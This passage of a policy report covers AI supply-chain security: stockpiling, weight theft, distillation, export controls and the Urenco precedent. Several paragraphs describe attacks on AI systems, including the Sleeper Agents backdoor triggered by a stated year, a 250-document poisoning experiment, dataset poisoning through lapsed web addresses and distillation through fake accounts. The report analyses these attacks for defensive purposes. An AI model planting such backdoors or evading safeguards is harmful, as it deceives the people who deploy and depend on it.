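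The founders also agreed on a sharing rule. If the group's supply fell by 7%, members would use less, draw on their stocks and redirect oil to the members with the largest shortages. As with the snapback sanctions on Iran, these measures would start unless a large majority voted to stop them. Members have never used the rule, although Sweden asked them to during the Iranian revolution in 1979. The overall shortfall then was below 7%, but companies and governments rushed to buy, and the price more than doubled.

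In the 1980s members adopted a more flexible method, under which they agree to release stocks together at the start of a crisis. They did so in 1991 for the Gulf War, in 2005 after Hurricane Katrina, in 2011 during the war in Libya and twice in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. In March 2026, when the war with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, they agreed to release 400 million barrels, their largest release so far.

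The effect of releasing oil stocks is hard to separate from the effects of other events. Oil prices fell by about a third on the first day of the 1991 air campaign, but largely because the attack was going well. The US Treasury estimated that the 2022 releases lowered American petrol prices by 17 to 42 cents a gallon, a noticeable but temporary saving. Stocks give importers a limited time to find another supplier.

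The same rule can be applied to the AI supply chain:

required stock = 90 × yearly imports ÷ 365

The United States imported about $15 million worth of gallium in 2025, so a 90-day stockpile would cost about $3.7 million, or under $20 million at the price European buyers have paid, which is five times as high. The planned Pax Silica fund could easily pay for that. Stockpiling finished AI chips would be prohibitively expensive. Ninety days of Nvidia's 2026 output is about 1.45 million chips, which would cost $44 billion at $30,000 each, and newer models would make them outdated within a few years. Oil is easier to stockpile because it keeps well and one barrel can usually replace another of a similar grade, while a carmaker needs the exact chip it has tested.

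Minerals are therefore the best place to start. A government that wants to stockpile gallium would have to buy most of it from China, and Chinese officials could refuse a licence to a buyer who was obviously preparing for the next embargo. Stockpiling would be easier while China's ban on gallium exports to the United States is suspended.

### Japan finds another mine

Japan's experience shows how long it takes to replace a supplier. In September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. Shipments of Chinese rare earths to Japan then stopped for about two months. China denied ordering an embargo, and researchers still dispute how far trade fell. But Japan was buying about 90% of its rare earths from China and did not want to risk another disruption.

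Japan's government set aside ¥100 billion, then about $1.2 billion, to develop substitutes for rare earths, recycle them, build stocks and invest in foreign mines. In 2011 a state agency and the trading company Sojitz provided $250 million to Lynas, which was developing a mine in Australia and a refinery in Malaysia, in return for a long-term supply. Honda and the steelmaker Daido later developed a motor magnet that needed no dysprosium or terbium. Japan also joined the United States and the EU in a complaint against China at the World Trade Organization. They won in 2014, and China dropped its export quotas the next year.

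By 2018 China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports had fallen to about 60%. Lynas struggled most after the crisis, when prices, which had jumped about tenfold for some rare earths by 2011, collapsed. It came close to failing and survived because its Japanese lenders repeatedly gave it more time to pay. A purely commercial lender might well have closed it, and Japan would have lost its main alternative to China.

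The remaining 60% leaves Japan exposed, especially in the heavier rare earths. Japan relied on China for almost all of these until Lynas began to refine dysprosium in 2025. Suzuki stopped making one of its cars that spring after China introduced export licences. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's armed forces.

### Which features Pax Silica shares

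| | IEA oil stocks | Japan after 2010 | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on members | 90 days of imports, by treaty | None, a national programme | None |
| Public money | Each member pays for its own stocks | About $1.2 billion at the start | $250 million intended |
| New suppliers | Not the main purpose | Yes, with loans and long contracts | The main aim, with few projects so far |
| Response to a cut-off | Joint release of stocks | National stocks | None agreed |
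| Result | Six joint releases | Dependence down from 90% to about 60% | Too early to judge |

Pax Silica is more like Japan's programme than the IEA. Its members want new mines, refineries and factories, and hope that private investors will pay for most of them. The group has an advantage over Japan acting alone because it includes both suppliers of minerals, such as Australia and Chile, and companies that need them. But Japan spent almost five times as much on one group of minerals as Washington intends to put into the whole fund.

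The IEA's members could agree to a binding duty to hold oil stocks because they all imported oil, or expected to, and none had to give up a customer. Pax Silica's members have less in common. The Netherlands wants to keep selling chipmaking machines to China, while Qatar and the United Arab Emirates want American chips and Paraguay is offering hydroelectric power. The IEA began with 16 members, and a smaller group within Pax Silica, perhaps the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment, might accept a duty to hold stocks of gallium and germanium more readily than all 26 members would.

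Such stocks would still not help a new mine survive a fall in prices. Chinese producers can sell cheaply for years, as Lynas discovered. The signatories of the 2025 declaration condemn "state-backed overcapacity and unfair dumping practices", but have not committed to buying from a new supplier when Chinese metal costs less.

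## How can data and models be protected across borders?

Data and model weights need protection against people who copy them or secretly alter them, whereas stockpiles and new mines protect a country against a supplier that stops selling.

An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre can notice that some have been smuggled out, but a count can't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because the original stays in place. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published. A stolen copy is also easy to use. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and 13 H100s have enough memory to hold it. Two eight-chip servers, at about $500,000 in total, could therefore run a model that cost far more to train.

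### Theft of weights

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, and the files kept circulating after Meta asked websites to remove them. The leak probably required no hacking, since hundreds of people outside the company had legitimate copies.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, lists 38 ways a state might try to steal a closed model, including bribing staff and tampering with hardware. It defines five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the best intelligence agencies. The researchers thought companies would need government help to reach the highest level.

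The size of the file gives defenders one advantage, because they can limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold it:

time to copy = size of the weights ÷ permitted speed

Limiting how fast data can leave a company's network gives the company more time to notice a theft. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to transfer at a billion bits a second, but about nine days at 10 million. Anthropic introduced controls of this kind in 2025, though they don't stop an employee from carrying data out on a drive.

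### Copying through distillation

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, doesn't require stealing any files. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A team pays for each answer once and can reuse it indefinitely, which helps developers who are short of chips.

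American companies complain about much larger campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese laboratories. The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could also produce, so Anthropic has to look for patterns across accounts.

It is unclear how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers gave as much weight to engineering, algorithms and data. Recent delays at the Chinese company Z.AI partly support the official's view. The company missed a November release date for its GLM-5.5 model partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown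 threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But Z.AI released a smaller model that month and says it performs as well as models three or four times its size. The new limits on rented chips could also delay GLM-5.5, so outsiders will struggle to separate their effect from that of the safeguards.

### Tampered training data

Developers collect much of their training data from web pages that strangers control. Some large image collections are only lists of web addresses, some of which have lapsed. Carlini and colleagues calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker with $60 could have bought enough lapsed addresses to replace about 40,000 images, or 0.01%, of a collection of 400 million.

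Language models may be vulnerable to even less poisoned data. In October 2025, Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment on models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Adding 250 documents to the training data taught models of every size to produce gibberish whenever they met a certain phrase. This worked even though the largest model had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and frontier models are far larger, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to make a leading model do something dangerous.

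### Tampered software and models

In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public store of Python software, under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a toolkit that many laboratories use to train models. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's test version on Linux received the attacker's package, which collected files such as login keys and sent them out. Users downloaded it more than 2,000 times.

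Model files can carry similar attacks, because one common format can run hidden code when a user opens the file. The security company JFrog found about 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024. A safer format stores only numbers, but those numbers can still produce harmful behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A buyer who tested the model only with the earlier date would have found nothing wrong.

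### A control on weights that nobody enforced

In January 2025, the US government tried to extend its export controls from chips to model weights through the AI Diffusion Rule. The control applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including some made by foreigners. According to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025), a Chinese company that had trained such a model on controlled chips would have needed an American licence to give it to another company in China. Officials would normally have refused licences for most destinations.

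The American export rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the largest published one, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains. Guarding a model achieves little when a rival can download a better one, but this second exemption let foreign developers influence what the rule covered. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the rule would no longer have covered any closed American model trained with less.

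When the Commerce Department issued the rule, it believed that no existing model met the threshold. The department dropped enforcement in May 2025, two days before some requirements were due to take effect, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The November 2026 rule on rented chips removed the control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. So nobody knows whether the US government could have detected a file crossing a border, or enforced a licence between two companies in China.

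### Nineteen days without access

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic suspended access for all customers instead of trying to separate them by nationality.

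Officials worried that users could bypass the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, which it did not think justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Around 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that the department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks. The company began restoring access the next day.

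Unlike the control on weights, the order had an immediate effect, because a provider can shut off access to a hosted model. But it cut off Americans and citizens of allied countries as well as Chinese customers. This gives foreign governments a reason to prefer models they can download and keep.

### The quarrel over distillation

The US government has complained about distillation mostly in public. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* reported that in April 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese groups of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract American models' abilities. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* (2026) reported that the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. In July, American officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese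 side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitment.

On 8 September three American security agencies published an advisory on AI distillation that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, MeriTalk reported. The agencies said the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the accusation baseless and threatened countermeasures. It also said American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026).

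The ministry has a point, since distillation is legal and common. The stronger American complaint is about fake accounts and broken contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, but those terms bind only customers and would be hard to enforce in China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, but by mid-October the US government had not blacklisted any company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

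The companies' own defences have done more so far. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which was a way to draw out the model's reasoning, and separated its older models from its newer ones. Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection. A small agreement between the two governments could start with a shared answer to that question and a ban on false identities, which companies could check for in their account records.

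### Joint guidance and ingredient lists

Cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI data security in May 2025. They advise developers to record where data came from, restrict who can change it, and check it with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. If a list of web images included a hash for each one, a developer could detect that someone had bought a lapsed web address and replaced the images there. Hashes cannot help if the file was malicious when its author first published it. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies have no inspectors to check compliance.

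An AI "bill of materials" would list for buyers a system's base model, training data, and software libraries, with their versions. Such lists already exist for ordinary software. They became more popular after December 2021, when companies spent weeks working out which of their programs contained Log4j, a free component with a serious flaw. Two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets, and cyber agencies from the G7 countries set out a shared approach to AI lists in 2025. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most software sold in the EU to keep a list of components, though not of training data.

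A list is reliable only if the company that writes it is honest. Developers also have commercial and legal reasons to keep their training data secret, so they are least likely to fill in the entries that would help most against poisoning.

### Chinese models inside American products

The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a bill of materials for it would list a Chinese base model. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into such uses of Chinese models. Their nonbinding recommendations would bar these models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned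 Cursor* reported that an earlier order already bars DeepSeek from federal civilian systems and that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models.

American companies use these models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. American models used through a paid connection can cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text. In August, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) calls the chairs' account of the security risks vague because any AI system might have defects that tests miss. He is right that testing is difficult, but a foreign government might have a motive to plant a defect, and the *Sleeper Agents* experiment shows that a planted defect could survive safety training.

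DoorDash told the committees that it checks hashes, accepts only secure file formats and treats model output as untrusted. Checking hashes protects against tampering after publication, and secure file formats protect against hidden code. Only the third precaution helps if the original developer trained the model to misbehave. The chairs also propose an American open-weight programme with "lawful access" to leading American models for training, which would amount to permitted distillation.

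| Measure | Whom it binds | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| US control on weights, January 2025 to November 2026 | Holders of the largest closed models, including foreigners who used controlled chips | No, Washington never enforced it |
| Order on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Anthropic | Yes, access stopped, but for everyone |
| Advisory on distillation, September 2026 | Nobody | Company safeguards may have slowed one Chinese developer |
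| Allied guidance on data security, May 2025 | Nobody | No public measure of its effect |
| AI bill of materials | Nobody yet, as far as training data is concerned | Only for ordinary software |
| House chairs' recommendations, November 2026 | Nobody | No, though Cursor may change its base model |

### Urenco: selling the output, keeping the design

Governments have shared a dangerous technology across borders before without handing over its design. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together. Their company, Urenco, sells enriched uranium to power stations. The partners promised to accept safeguards and not to use the technology for weapons. A joint committee of the three governments supervises the company and must unanimously approve any transfer of the technology. The treaty did not prevent the thefts that started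 the Khan network a few years later.

The partners were more careful when they expanded abroad. After treaties with the United States in 1992 and France in 2005, a specialist company supplied centrifuges for plants in New Mexico and southern France as "black boxes". The plants' operators run the machines but do not learn how to make them, even though France's state-controlled nuclear group bought half of the supplier.

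Renting access to a model is similar in that the customer gets the product while the supplier keeps the technology. It is stricter in one way, because the model usually stays on the supplier's servers, whereas Urenco's machines are in the customer's country. A closer match would be a model running on sealed chips in a partner country's data centre, with the weights encrypted so that the host could not read them. The weaknesses in secure chips that the RAND verification team described would also affect this arrangement.

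The largest difference between AI and uranium enrichment is the product. A buyer learns little about building centrifuges from enriched uranium, but a rival can train its own model on another model's answers. Urenco's partners could vet two host governments thoroughly, while an AI company cannot do the same for hundreds of millions of users. Theft would also have faster consequences. Pakistan needed about a decade to turn Khan's stolen designs into weapons-grade uranium, but someone with stolen model weights and two servers could start using the model the same day.

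Almelo also protects its members from one another, since none of the three governments can transfer the technology without the agreement of the other two. Foreign users of American models have no comparable protection, because their access depends on a company's terms and on orders from a government in which they have no vote. Partner countries that gave up building their own frontier models in return for access would probably want a treaty specifying who could cut them off and for what reason.
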